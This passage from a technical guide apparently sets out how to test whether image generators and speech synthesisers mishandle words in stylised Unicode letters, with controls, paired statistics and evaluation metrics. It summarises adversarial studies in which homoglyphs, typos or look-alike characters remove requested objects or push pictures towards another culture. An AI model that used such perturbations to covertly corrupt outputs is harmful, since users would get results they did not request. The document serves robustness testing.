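They excluded three-letter words because a badly altered short word can look like a different word. A reader may see "ban" where the original was "man" and still find it perfectly legible. A test should therefore use longer words and ask readers to type what they see, since asking only whether a word is legible would not reveal these mistakes.

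There is a precedent in *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a set of Chinese texts with altered characters. Two people independently identified the original of each of 572 altered characters without any context, giving 1,144 answers. A short version for stylised words could work as follows:

1. Recruit readers who have not seen the test words, and divide them among the devices that users have, such as Windows computers, iPhones and Android phones.
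2. Show each word as live text in a browser or in the system's own text box. A screenshot would show everyone the tester's font, and would hide the fact that some devices turn pairs of regional indicators into flags.
3. Ask the readers to type the word in ordinary letters or to choose "I can't read this". Ignore differences in capitalisation when scoring the answers.
4. Show each reader a given word in only one style, because someone who has read "horse" in circled letters will recognise it more easily in squared ones.
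5. Mix in some plain words to identify careless readers. Seth and colleagues excluded 686 workers who failed their first quality check.
6. Afterwards, show the whole prompt and ask what picture or sentence the reader would expect.

With four styles and three kinds of device, 48 readers provide 12 answers for each word in each style, four from each kind of device. If all 12 are correct, the 95% interval for the share of people who can read the word starts at 73.5%. Four answers per kind of device are too few to estimate a precise rate, but enough to reveal when a device displays a word as flags.

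If readers on one kind of device cannot read a word, the tester should exclude that combination of word and device from the fault count. The tester can keep words that people misread alone but understand in the prompt. Seth and colleagues treat legibility without context as a lower bound, since the rest of a sentence often helps people work out a word. Context may help the system too, so the tester should report these words separately.

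### The controls

Each control changes the prompt to isolate one possible explanation. The table uses the image prompt, but the same changes work in a sentence for a speech synthesiser.

| Version | Prompt | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain word | Please draw me a cat | Errors and variation that occur without any change to the text |
| Capitals | Please draw me a CAT | An effect of capital letters alone |
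| Word deleted | Please draw me a | A correct guess from the rest of the prompt |
| Misspelling | Please draw me a kat | An effect of any unusual spelling |
| Nonsense word | Please draw me a fep | An effect of any unknown word |
| Real flag emoji | Please draw me a 🇨🇦 | An association with flags, if the system ignores even a real flag |
| Separated regional indicators | Please draw me a 🇨 🇦 🇹 | The joining of letters into flags |
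| Mathematical bold | Please draw me a 𝐜𝐚𝐭 | A problem limited to regional indicators, if this version fails too |

Squared letters and regional indicators have no lowercase forms, so restyling a word in either also capitalises it. Capitals alone may change the output. Given "CAT", an image generator may draw construction machinery, because CAT is a brand of it, and a speech synthesiser may read out three separate letters.

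Misspellings are an especially important comparison. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, human judges found that lookalike characters spoiled 74–85% of the pictures and typing errors 73–84%, depending on the prompts and the search method. The two rates differed by less than two percentage points within each set of prompts. The search continued until it had done a set amount of damage or run out of steps, which would tend to make the rates similar. Even so, a tester who tried only lookalikes might have blamed the characters for damage that typing errors can also cause.

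A misspelling should change a letter inside the target word without producing another real word, such as "car", and should leave the spaces alone. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which concerns the text encoder CLIP, includes an example of two changed characters turning "A woman stands" into "Avwomanastands". That change affects three words at once, so it would be a poor comparison for one stylised word.

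The spaces in 🇨 🇦 🇹 could cause trouble even with ordinary letters, so the tester should add a plain "c a t" with exactly the same separators as a control, whether these are visible or zero-width spaces. Mathematical bold needs no separators and takes as many bytes as unseparated regional indicators, but has no connection with flags.

Another useful version restyles a word other than the target. SinoGlyphBench provides versions that alter only the key part of a text, only the rest, or both. In the cat prompt, the tester could restyle "Please" and leave "cat" plain. If the cat is still missing from the image, stylised letters can disrupt the system even when the important word is intact. For speech, this version shows whether a stylised word disrupts how the synthesiser speaks the words around it.

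Each of these changes belongs in a separate version of the prompt, because a prompt that combined a misspelling with stylised letters could fail for either reason. *See the Text* (2025) uses separate conditions for typing errors, lookalike letters and changes to whole words in its tests of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a smaller version of Qwen-Image's text encoder.

Each prompt has twelve versions: the eight in the table, the plain "c a t", the restyled "Please", "cat" in circled letters, and "cat" in squared letters. With 15 seeds per version, that makes 180 pictures per prompt, or 1,800 for ten prompts. A tester with a smaller budget can use fewer seeds, but every version of a prompt should use the same ones.

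## Measuring the change in generated images

An image generator starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture with each new seed. If a stylised prompt for a cat produces a picture without one, the tester cannot tell from that picture alone whether the styling or chance caused the omission. A fair test compares many pictures from the plain and the stylised prompt, using the same criterion for each picture.

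### Running both prompts on the same seeds

The tester chooses a list of seeds, say 1 to 20, and runs both prompts on each, so that the two pictures in each pair start from the same noise. The model version, image size, number of steps and guidance scale (how strongly the text steers the picture) must also stay the same. The two pictures may still differ in pose or background, because the text vectors influence every step. But a starting noise that rarely turns into a recognisable cat will put both prompts at a disadvantage.

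The following numbers are invented. With 20 seeds, the plain prompt produces a cat every time and the stylised prompt produces one three times.

| | Cat in the stylised picture | No cat in the stylised picture |
|---|---|---|
| Cat in the plain picture | 3 | 17 |
| No cat in the plain picture | 0 | 0 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the 17 pairs that changed. If styling had no effect, each of these pairs would be as likely to gain a cat as to lose one, like the toss of a coin. The probability that all 17 go the same way, whichever way that is, is

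p = 2 × 0.5¹⁷ = 2/131,072 ≈ 0.000015

If a pairs lose the cat, b pairs gain one, and n = a + b, the general formula is

p = 2 × Σ C(n, k) × 0.5ⁿ, with k running from 0 to the smaller of a and b

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n, and any result above 1 counts as 1. One gained cat alongside the 17 losses would raise p to about 0.00014. Five changed pairs can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05, since even five losses and no gains give 0.0625. Six losses and no gains give 0.031.

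The tester should also report the failure rate, because the p-value does not measure the size of the effect. Here the rate is 17 out of 20, or 85%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 62.1% to 96.8%. If the plain prompt also fails on some seeds, the difference between the two prompts' failure rates is more informative.

A large test set needs a stricter threshold. Ten prompts with eleven altered versions each make 110 comparisons with the plain prompt, and at a threshold of 0.05, about five of them could look significant by chance. Dividing the threshold by 110 gives 0.00045. With 15 seeds, a version then needs at least 13 changed pairs, all in the same direction, to be significant. The tester can avoid much of this correction by naming one main comparison in advance and counting each word once. If all ten words have a lower success rate in circled letters than in plain ones, p is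 0.002, and the result applies to more than the word "cat".

Some services do not let the user set a seed, so the tester has two independent groups of pictures and can compare them with Fisher's exact test. For the same counts, this gives a p-value of about 0.00000003, which is smaller than the paired value because Fisher's test uses all 40 pictures. Pairing helps most when the plain prompt fails on some seeds. A fixed seed may not be enough for a system like Qwen-Image-2.0, where a language model rewrites the prompt first. If the rewriting is itself random, the tester should fix its random choices too, or save the rewritten prompts.

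### Deciding whether the cat is there

The most reliable judges are people who do not know which prompt produced each picture. The tester shuffles the pictures, removes file names that reveal the prompt, and asks two people to judge each picture independently. A checklist works better than a single question about cats because it also records what appeared in the cat's place. It could include a cat, another animal, a flag and written letters. A cat in front of a Canadian flag passes the test for the requested object, but the flag is still a change the prompt's author did not ask for. A picture of the letters "CAT" fails, unless the author asked for lettering.

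Gao and colleagues used a rating scale instead. Three people rated how well each picture matched the original prompt, and an altered prompt counted as a success for the attack if its picture scored more than one point lower than the plain one. If the altered prompt's picture scored more than one point higher, the researchers removed the case from the total:

Success rate = N(worse) / (N(total) − N(better))

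If 100 altered prompts produce 80 pictures that are clearly worse and 5 that are clearly better, the formula excludes the 5 better ones and gives 80/95, or 84.2%, rather than 80%. Those 5 are evidence that pictures can differ by more than a point for reasons unrelated to damage, so it is better to keep them, as the McNemar test does.

An object detector is faster than human judges, and it cannot misread the stylised letters because it receives only the picture. *Imag-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how well generators follow instructions, uses the detector YOLO-26 to check the number, position and size of objects. It assesses colour, emotion and "cohesiveness" by questioning Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. The model's agreement with people on cohesiveness rarely exceeded 70%. Such models are therefore not yet a general replacement for human judges, though finding a cat should be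 easier than judging cohesiveness.

Qwen3-VL is also the text encoder of Qwen-Image-2.0, so a tester who uses it to judge that generator's pictures should ask about a "cat" in plain letters, and preferably use an unrelated model as well. People should check a sample of any detector's answers for both the plain and the stylised prompt. If the stylised prompt tends to produce cartoon cats and the detector recognises only photographic ones, the measured failure rate will be too high.

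### CLIP similarity

Researchers often replace the yes-or-no question with a score from CLIP, the model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts the prompt c into a vector g(c) and the picture x into a vector h(x), and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by 100:

S(c, x) = max(0, 100 × cos(g(c), h(x)))

The score is not a percentage, and different versions of CLIP give different values for the same picture.

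This formula must use the plain prompt, even for pictures generated from the stylised one. CLIP may have the same difficulty with stylised letters as the generator, especially when the generator uses a CLIP text encoder. If both associate the stylised "cat" with flags, scoring against the stylised prompt could give a high score to a picture of a flag and a low score to a good picture of a cat, so the results would not show the fault.

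Plain text does not remove every shared weakness. CLIP can respond to words written inside a picture, so a drawing of the letters "CAT" may score well for "cat". A scoring model that differs from the generator's encoder is therefore a sensible choice. Gao and colleagues used one CLIP model to search for damaging changes and a close relative of it to evaluate them. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, went further by using a scoring model trained on a different dataset from the generator's text encoder.

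CLIP scores also change when an image is altered in ways people can't see. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang and Wan, 2025) compared three automatic scores on 1,000 prompts. CLIPScore is the CLIP similarity described above. VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture matches the prompt. DSGScore splits the prompt into small parts and checks each one. Zhang and Wan then brightened every pixel by one level out of 255, which is invisible to people, and scored the pictures again.

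| Score | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Average change after brightening | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 25.76 | 26.39 | 0.74 | 7.30 |
| VQAScore | 76.26 | 91.18 | 0.44 | 10.36 |
| DSGScore | 83.23 | 93.66 | 3.09 | 50.00 |

Stable Diffusion 3 is much newer than version 1.5, but their CLIP scores differ by less than the average change from the invisible brightening. VQAScore separates the two generators far better. The brightening changes were measured on single pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 and may partly cancel out in an average. Still, a drop of five or six points in one picture's CLIP score is weak evidence that the cat has disappeared.

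Zhang and Wan also found that a statistically significant difference can be hard to notice in practice. On one seed, the generator PixArt-Sigma had a significantly higher average VQAScore than Stable Diffusion XL, 87.16 against 86.01, yet it scored higher on only 49% of the prompts and lower on 50%. For stylised letters, the tester should therefore report the share of seeds on which the stylised picture scores lower than the plain one, next to the average.

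### Distances between two sets of pictures

Gao and colleagues also developed measures that compare the whole set of pictures from the altered prompt with the set from the plain one. They used these measures to find damaging changes to prompts, but a tester can also calculate them for a stylised word chosen in advance.

#### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) depends on how similar the pictures are within each set and across the two sets. If x stands for pictures from the stylised prompt, y for pictures from the plain prompt, and κ for the cosine similarity of two picture vectors, then

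MMD² = mean κ(x, x′) + mean κ(y, y′) − 2 × mean κ(x, y)

If the average similarity is 0.80 within the stylised set, 0.85 within the plain set and 0.60 between them, MMD² is 0.80 + 0.85 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.45. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this part.

Even two sets of pictures from the same plain prompt have a distance above zero, because the first two averages include each picture's similarity to itself, which is always 1. If different pictures of a cat have an average similarity of 0.80, the expected MMD² between two independent sets of 15 is 2 × (1 − 0.80)/15, or about 0.027. The tester should measure this baseline by running the plain prompt on a second list of seeds.

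MMD's main weakness is that it does not show what changed. Changing photographs of cats to paintings of cats could produce a larger value than removing the cat from a few pictures. With cosine similarity, MMD² equals the squared distance between the average vectors of the two sets (with each vector scaled to length 1), so it misses changes in how varied the pictures are if the average stays the same.

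#### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Gao and colleagues approximate it as

KL ≈ −mean e(x, c) + mean log p(x | c′) + constant

Here c is the plain prompt, c′ is the altered one, and e(x, c) is CLIP similarity multiplied by a fixed number. The first part grows when the pictures no longer match the plain prompt, and the second grows when they become less varied. The second part depends on p(x | c′), the probability of each picture under the altered prompt, which is impossible to calculate from a handful of pictures, so the researchers tried two substitutes.

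One substitute is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the altered prompt. This is unsuitable for stylised letters because CLIP would have to process them too, so the score could change even if the pictures did not. It also performed poorly in the experiments with typing errors and look-alikes, so Gao and colleagues left it out of some later tests.

The other substitute compares each picture with a list of common texts t:

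mean [log Σ exp(e(x, t)) − e(x, c)]

If the list includes the plain prompt, the expression in brackets is the negative logarithm of the probability that CLIP assigns to that prompt among the texts on the list. A probability of 0.90 gives 0.11, and 0.05 gives 3.00. The result depends heavily on the list. If a picture shows a flag but no text on the list mentions flags, CLIP may still give the cat description the highest probability because the others fit even worse. A tester should therefore include the likely replacements, such as "a flag" and "the letters C, A, T".

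#### Two-sample test

The third measure reduces each picture to its CLIP similarity with the plain prompt and compares the averages of the two sets with a t-test:

t = (mean S(plain) − mean S(stylised)) / √(variance(plain)/N + variance(stylised)/N)

With averages of 27 and 23, standard deviations of 2 and 3, and 15 pictures in each set, t is about 4.3. If the pictures share seeds, a paired t-test on the differences is more appropriate.

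This test has all the weaknesses of CLIP similarity, and the average can hide occasional failures. If the cat is missing from three of 20 pictures and each of those scores 8 points lower as a result, the average falls by only 1.2 points, although a person looking at the pictures would notice the problem immediately.

### What typing errors and look-alikes did to Stable Diffusion

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of four sources and applied three kinds of change: typing errors, look-alike characters (such as a zero for the letter o) and similar-sounding spellings (such as "read" for "red"). They searched for damaging changes, guided by either the two-sample test or MMD. The table shows the results for the simple prompts from ChatGPT, which had a CLIP similarity of 27.61 before the changes.

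| Change | Guide for the search | Average number of character edits | CLIP similarity afterwards | Success rate according to human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Two-sample test | 2.92 | 23.21 | 84.34% |
| Look-alikes | Two-sample test | 2.27 | 23.09 | 84.65% |
| Sound-alikes | Two-sample test | 5.38 | 22.67 | 86.16% |
| Typing errors | MMD | 1.77 | 24.54 | 84.21% |
| Look-alikes | MMD | 1.15 | 24.88 | 84.36% |
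| Sound-alikes | MMD | 3.81 | 26.08 | 80.02% |

Across the four sources, the success rate for sound-alikes ranged from 70% to 86%, similar to the ranges for the other two kinds. Some successful edits were small, with MMD-guided look-alikes changing only slightly more than one character per prompt on average.

The table also shows that CLIP similarity tracks human judgement poorly. Sound-alikes lowered it by 4.94 points in one search and only 1.53 in the other, but the human success rates were similar, at 86% and 80%. The two-sample test is based on CLIP similarity, so the search that used it favoured changes that lower a score very close to the one in the table, which exaggerated the drop. Choosing words or styles by their effect on CLIP would have the same effect.

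These rates depend partly on the search for damaging changes. On the simple prompts, with fewer than half of the words altered, CLIP similarity fell more than twice as fast under the better search methods as under random typing errors or look-alikes. The human success rates also lack a baseline, because Gao and colleagues do not report how often two pictures from the same plain prompt would differ by more than one point, although some pairs surely would.

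The researchers repeated the attack on DALL-E 2, an older generator from OpenAI, only as a case study with example pictures. The experiments on Stable Diffusion are good evidence that a few characters can spoil that system's pictures, but they did not test whole words in stylised letters.

### What one homoglyph did to DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Struppek and colleagues replaced one Latin letter in a prompt with a homoglyph and found that the pictures shifted towards the culture associated with the homoglyph's script. When they gave DALL-E 2 the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" with a Greek capital alpha in place of the A, it drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, and two of the four pictures resembled Athens. Changing a minor word such as "a" or "of" can therefore alter a picture even when the main noun is intact, which is a good reason to include the control with a restyled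 "Please".

To measure this effect, they created the Relative Bias score:

Relative Bias = (1/N) × Σ [S(x̃ᵢ, zᵢ) − S(xᵢ, zᵢ)] / S(xᵢ, zᵢ)

The picture xᵢ comes from the plain prompt and x̃ᵢ from the prompt with the homoglyph. S is the cosine similarity from CLIP, without the factor of 100, and zᵢ is a version of the prompt that names the culture in ordinary letters. If a picture's similarity to "A small Greek town" rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the Relative Bias for that picture is 50%.

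The experiment used ten prompts about people, ten about buildings and ten about other subjects such as food and clothing. Each prompt had a placeholder for an extra character, as in "A small # town". The researchers removed the placeholder for the plain version and replaced it with a homoglyph for the other, so they measured the effect of inserting a character rather than replacing a letter. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make ten pictures for each version of each prompt, with the same seeds for both versions, which gave 200 pictures for each homoglyph in each group of prompts.

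The researchers tested five homoglyphs and published the scores only as bar charts. The Greek letter mainly affected buildings. The Korean and African letters strongly affected pictures of people, the Arabic letter affected all three groups, and the Cyrillic letter had a weaker but noticeable effect. DALL-E 2 showed a similar pattern with more variation. It did not accept seeds at the time, and they made only four pictures per prompt.

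A tester can adapt Relative Bias to stylised letters by using "a flag" as z. The score would then measure whether regional indicators push pictures towards flags, but it would miss any association the tester didn't choose. If the cat turns into a mailbox, the Relative Bias for flags may be close to zero. Dividing by the starting similarity also inflates small changes when that similarity is low. A rise from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as 100%, while a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 counts as 25%.

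#### Missing objects

A smaller experiment in the same work more closely resembles the case of the missing cat. Struppek and colleagues replaced the B in "Big Ben in the rain" with its Cyrillic lookalike, and DALL-E 2 drew rainy places without the tower. For multi-word names, such as "New York", they had to replace a letter in each word. They report that they could hide any object this way, but they give example pictures rather than a failure rate.

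These results resemble the Qwen-Image demonstration, in which flags appeared instead of a cat. In both cases the requested object was missing, although a person could still read the prompt. The two cases differed in the characters replaced and in the text encoder, which Struppek and colleagues consider the main source of the effect.

#### Longer prompts and later versions

The cultural effect became weaker in long, detailed prompts and sometimes disappeared, although adding more homoglyphs could strengthen it again. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar difference for a method that replaces or adds whole words, which succeeded on 91.1% of short texts and 81.2% of long ones. Results from "Please draw me a cat" may therefore overestimate the effect for users who write long descriptions.

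Struppek and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the cultural effects were generally smaller than in version 1.5. The effects of the Cyrillic and African letters almost vanished, but the effect of the Korean letter seemed stronger. So a newer version can improve on some characters and get worse on others, which is another reason to report each family of stylised letters separately.

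### Evidence from newer studies

The most detailed recent measurements of how character changes affect generated images still use older generators. *Robustness in Both Domains* tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its successor XL on captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A search altered up to four characters in each caption to move the text encoder's vector as far as possible from the original. The search could not create new English words, because without that rule it turned "bear" into "beer" and the generator correctly drew beer. The table gives the average CLIP similarity between the pictures and the original captions.

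| Characters changed | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.90 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 28.33 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 24.65 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 21.45 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 19.07 |

At every step, the newer generator's score had fallen somewhat less in total, but the decline was still steep. The scores also stayed far above zero, so a tester should not expect a picture without the requested object to score 0.

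These edits are a worst case, like those of Gao and colleagues. *ProTIP* (2024) is closer to a reliability test because it makes five kinds of random character-level changes and estimates how likely they are to alter the output. To exclude changes of meaning, such as "ball" to "bell", it keeps only altered prompts that CLIP scores as similar to the original. This filter would be a problem for stylised letters, because it might reject words that every reader understands and so leave out the cases the test should count.

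Most studies of more recent generators change something other than the characters. *MetaLogic* (2025) gave Flux.dev and DALL-E 3 pairs of prompts with the same logical meaning but different wording. The pictures failed to match in 54% of cases when the prompts differed by the commutative law, which only changes the order of the parts, and in 86% when they differed by the distributive law. The errors included missing objects and unexpected text, which a tester might blame on stylised letters. Tests of these generators therefore need controls with ordinary letters as much as tests of older ones do.

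*MMDT* (2025) tested image generators on prompts designed to cause errors. The best one, Flux, was correct on 61.60% of them on average. DALL-E 3 was more robust than DALL-E 2, but it was also better on the unaltered prompts (80.76% correct compared with 61.34%). Part of its advantage may come from drawing better pictures in general, so a comparison of two generators should always include their results on unaltered prompts.

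*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) compares CLIP scores before and after a mixture of changes to the prompt, some made by a program and some by a language model, so it cannot isolate the effect of unusual characters. It also describes a higher robustness score as a sign of greater sensitivity to changes, but then treats the highest score, which belongs to the generator Kolors, as a sign of greater stability. Because of this inconsistency, the CLIP scores are a safer basis for comparison.

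Imag-Eval, from August 2026, comes closer to testing character-level changes in current systems. It found that typing errors in a prompt made generators worse at drawing text at most difficulty levels. In 30% of the failures, the picture contained a different misspelling from the one in the prompt. This suggests that current generators still have trouble with unusual spellings, but the test measured the letters in the picture, not whether a requested object appeared.

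As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often a current image generator loses an object because its name is in stylised letters. The older experiments still offer useful designs, and they show that changing a few characters in a readable way can remove an object or move a picture towards another culture. Their percentages apply to Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, which used CLIP text encoders, whereas Qwen-Image uses a much larger language model to encode text. Even the change from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.1 altered which homoglyphs had an effect.

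## Measuring the damage to synthesised speech

A tester can measure the damage to speech by recording the synthesiser's output for the plain and stylised versions of a sentence, transcribing both recordings with a speech recogniser, and counting the words that differ from the plain text. This round-trip test is easy to run on hundreds of recordings. However, the result depends partly on the recogniser, which can output the right word when the audio is wrong or get a clear word wrong, so people need to listen to some of the recordings too.

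### The procedure

1. Choose one voice. If the system copies a voice from a reference recording, use the same recording every time.
2. Synthesise every version of the sentence with the same list of seeds, such as 1 to 20. Save the length of each recording and the time the system took to generate it.
3. Transcribe each recording with two recognisers from different families, both set to English.
4. Remove capitals and punctuation from the transcript and from the plain sentence, then compare the two.
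5. Note whether the target word is correct and how many of the other words are wrong.
6. Ask people to listen to a sample of the recordings and type what they hear.

The transcript of every version is compared with the plain sentence. If the reference text contained 𝐜𝐚𝐭, a correct transcript of "cat" could count as an error. A transcript of the plain recording is also a poor reference. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) found in *Too Good to Be True* that using a recogniser's own transcript of clean audio as the reference raised its measured accuracy by about two percentage points. Leaving punctuation in the reference text lowered the measured accuracy of two other recognisers by about ten points, because they do not write punctuation.

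Some synthesisers, such as Kokoro-82M, produce the same recording whatever the seed, so Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, tested Kokoro-82M with four voices instead of four seeds. For systems that do vary, the tester should average over all the seeds rather than keep the best recording, because a user normally hears only one. With the synthesiser F5-TTS, the main recogniser in that study missed 1.51% of words in a single recording, but missed 0.63% in every one of eight recordings of the same sentence.

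### Errors on the target word and on its neighbours

The word error rate (WER) combines wrong, missing and added words into one figure, so it does not show where in the sentence the errors occurred. The table shows some possible results when "cat" is stylised in the 12-word sentence from the CosyVoice demonstration, "Once upon a time, there was a magical cat who could fly".

| What the recording contains | Errors | WER | Target word | Other words damaged |
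|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except "cat" | 1 | 8.3% | Lost | 0 of 11 |
| Everything except "magical cat who" | 3 | 25% | Lost | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| "Cat" is clear, but "magical" and "who" are not | 2 | 16.7% | Correct | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| The Unicode names of three regional indicators in place of "cat" | 15 | 125% | Lost | 0 of 11 |

In the last row, 15 words replace one, which counts as one wrong word and 14 added ones. This gives the row by far the highest WER in the table, although a listener would understand the other 11 words. The second row has a WER of only 25%, but its fault is arguably more serious for the system's developers because it damages text that the writer never changed.

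A tester should therefore report results for the target word and the other words separately, and list added words by where they occur. Sentence length is another reason to do this, because omitting "cat" adds 8.3 percentage points to the WER in a sentence of 12 words but only 4.2 in one of 24. The WER also gives every word the same weight, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on how researchers evaluate speech synthesis. Omitting the "a" before "magical" would therefore raise the WER as much as omitting "cat".

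For the target word, the exact McNemar test from the previous section applies unchanged, since each seed gives one plain and one stylised recording. The other words need more care because errors within a recording are not independent. Twenty recordings contain 220 other words. If 11 of them are wrong, the rate is 5%, but that could mean one completely garbled recording or 11 recordings with one small error each. Borodin and colleagues account for this by randomly resampling whole sentences, with replacement, 4,000 times and recalculating the error rate each time. A simpler option is to report how many recordings have an error in at least one other word, without subtracting a baseline until the same count is available for the plain recordings.

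### Recognisers that guess the word

A speech recogniser can hide damage because it uses the surrounding words to identify unclear ones. If the audio contains "a magical", then a short noise, then "who could fly", the recogniser may write "cat" because a noun has to come there and "cat" fits both the noise and the story. The transcript is then correct, although a listener would notice the fault.

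Luo and Wan (2026), in *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors in Chinese News*, measured this effect on 110 news texts containing difficult items such as sports scores, aircraft names and units. People listened to the recordings before looking at the transcripts. A Xiaomi synthesiser misread the item in 55 texts, and at least one speech recogniser wrote the correct form in 46 of those. The original CosyVoice model misread the item in 78 texts, and at least one recogniser wrote the correct form in 51 of them.

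These figures do not show how often recognisers hide errors in general, because Luo and Wan chose texts where they expected problems. Some of the effect is also specific to such texts. The score "13-11" looks the same on the page whether someone reads it as a score or a range, but a transcript of a garbled "cat" has no such ambiguity.

Sentence context did help to hide some errors, however. When the researchers cut the misread item out of the recording and transcribed it alone, 18 of the 46 hidden errors became visible. For some items, this comparison used one recogniser for the full sentence and another for the clip. A cleaner check used Qwen3-ASR for both and gave a similar result. Of the 19 errors hidden in its full-sentence transcripts, 12 appeared when it transcribed only the clip.

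The choice of recogniser made an even larger difference. Across the 97 recordings from both synthesisers that had hidden errors, Qwen3-ASR wrote the correct form in 40, while another recogniser, Paraformer, did so in only two.

Transcribing the target word as a separate clip is a useful extra check, but very short clips cause problems of their own, and 13 of the 46 produced no transcript. Before the experiment, a tester can also check whether the recogniser fills in the word from context. To do this, the tester takes a good recording of the plain sentence, replaces "cat" with silence or noise of the same length, and transcribes the result. If the recogniser still writes "cat", the sentence is unsuitable for that recogniser, and the tester should choose one in which many different nouns could fill the gap.

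#### Strong and weak recognisers

Modern recognisers can transcribe damaged speech more accurately than people. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann asked 20 people to transcribe real speech with added noise, and the same speech after noise-removal software had processed it. On the noisy recordings, people had a word accuracy (100% minus the WER) of 85.6%, while the recogniser Whisper Large v3 Turbo had 94.1%. QuartzNet, an older and much smaller model, had 58.2%.

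Whisper's scores were too high, but they tracked the human listeners' scores across the different kinds of recording (correlation 0.97) more closely than those of QuartzNet, the weaker recogniser (0.74). A strong recogniser is therefore a reasonable first choice for comparing plain and stylised sentences. A second recogniser could be wav2vec 2.0, which relies less on context because it does not use the words it has already written to predict the next one.

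Whisper also sometimes gets stuck and repeats the same words, which in one case produced a word accuracy of −2,061%, or a WER of 2,161%. If the other 99 recordings in a set of 100 were perfect, this transcript would raise the average WER to 21.6%. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann limit the WER of each recording to 100% for this reason. In a test of stylised letters, the tester should first check the audio, because a synthesiser can also get stuck, although a transcript with hundreds of words from a four-second recording must be a recognition error.

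### Recognisers that miss a clear word

The opposite error, in which the recogniser misses a correctly spoken word, makes a synthesiser look worse than it is. Borodin and colleagues ran three recognisers on human recordings of audiobook sentences. The one they mainly studied missed 1.5% of common words (those that occur at least about 32 times per million words) and 32.9% of very rare ones. On a second set of recordings, with more names and numbers, it missed 66.7% of the very rare words.

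They then counted a word as a synthesis error only if none of the three recognisers could find it in any of the recordings. For very rare words in the audiobook sentences, this reduced the apparent error rate from 10.1% to 3.4% for F5-TTS and from 13.4% to 4.7% for Kokoro. Across all words, about half of the remaining errors were spelling variants, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy", or similar problems unrelated to pronunciation. The researchers had not yet run a listening test, so even the lower figures are estimates.

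Everyday words are the best target words for speech. Comparing the result with the plain sentence removes some of the recogniser's own errors, since a recogniser that has trouble with "cat" will miss it in both versions. The tester should also accept "Kat" as a correct transcript, because it sounds the same.

Dropping every word that the recogniser misses in the plain recording can discard the most interesting cases. In the experiments by Borodin and colleagues, the synthesisers most often got wrong the same words that one recogniser missed in human speech. The other two recognisers found errors in 3.9% to 4.9% of those audiobook words, compared with 0.2% of the rest. A person should listen to the plain recording before the tester removes a word from the set.

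#### Settling disagreements

When the recognisers disagree, a third label is better than forcing a decision. Luo (2026), in *CN-NewsTTS Bench*, a test of how synthesisers read Chinese news, lists correct and incorrect readings for each item and checks the transcripts of three recognisers against the lists. The item is correct or wrong if at least two recognisers agree, and unknown otherwise. Three figures summarise the result:

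Strict accuracy = correct / all items

Coverage = (correct + wrong) / all items

Resolved accuracy = correct / (correct + wrong)

Microsoft's Azure synthesiser had 750 correct items, none wrong and 242 unknown. Its resolved accuracy was 100%, but its strict accuracy was 75.6%.

For the stylised "cat", the list of wrong readings could include "flag", "Canada", "regional indicator" and the three letters read separately. Badly distorted audio will often match neither list and count as unknown. Strict accuracy is the safer main figure because resolved accuracy would leave out these unknowns, which are the kind of failure that Zhang and colleagues reported for CosyVoice.

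#### Systems with a built-in recogniser

Some synthesisers generate several recordings of a sentence, transcribe them with a speech recogniser, and keep the one with the fewest errors. Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, found that this selection looks more successful if the evaluation uses a recogniser from the same family. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) warns of a similar problem when a recogniser was trained on synthetic speech from the company that made the synthesiser. The tester should use at least one recogniser unrelated to the synthesiser.

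Built-in selection could also fail on stylised text if the system compares its transcripts with the raw prompt. A correct "cat" would never match the stylised word, so good and bad readings would receive the same penalty and selection would not favour the good ones.

### Listening tests

Listeners should type what they hear instead of rating how good it sounds. Yang and colleagues note that ratings on the usual five-point scale now cluster near the top, and that they vary with the listener's mood and equipment. A rating also cannot show which word was lost.

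The test can follow de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann's design. Their listeners could replay a recording, had a special mark for anything they could not understand, and rarely heard the same sentence twice. As in the reading test, each person should hear only one version of each sentence and should not see the prompt or transcript beforehand. Luo and Wan had a second person check every judgement, and a separate relabelling of 30 recordings fully matched the original labels for 23. Two listeners per recording are therefore a sensible minimum.

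The sample should include every recording on which the recognisers disagree, and a random selection of those they both transcribed correctly. Without the second group, the tester would not find errors that both recognisers missed. If people find no errors in 30 recordings from that group, the 95% interval for the share that contain an error runs from 0% to 11.6%. With 100 recordings, the upper limit falls to 3.6%.

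It also helps to ask listeners whether any part of the sentence sounded like another language or like noise, because the WER does not distinguish these from an ordinary wrong word, and a recogniser set to English may transcribe foreign sounds as English words.

### Wrong speech that sounds natural

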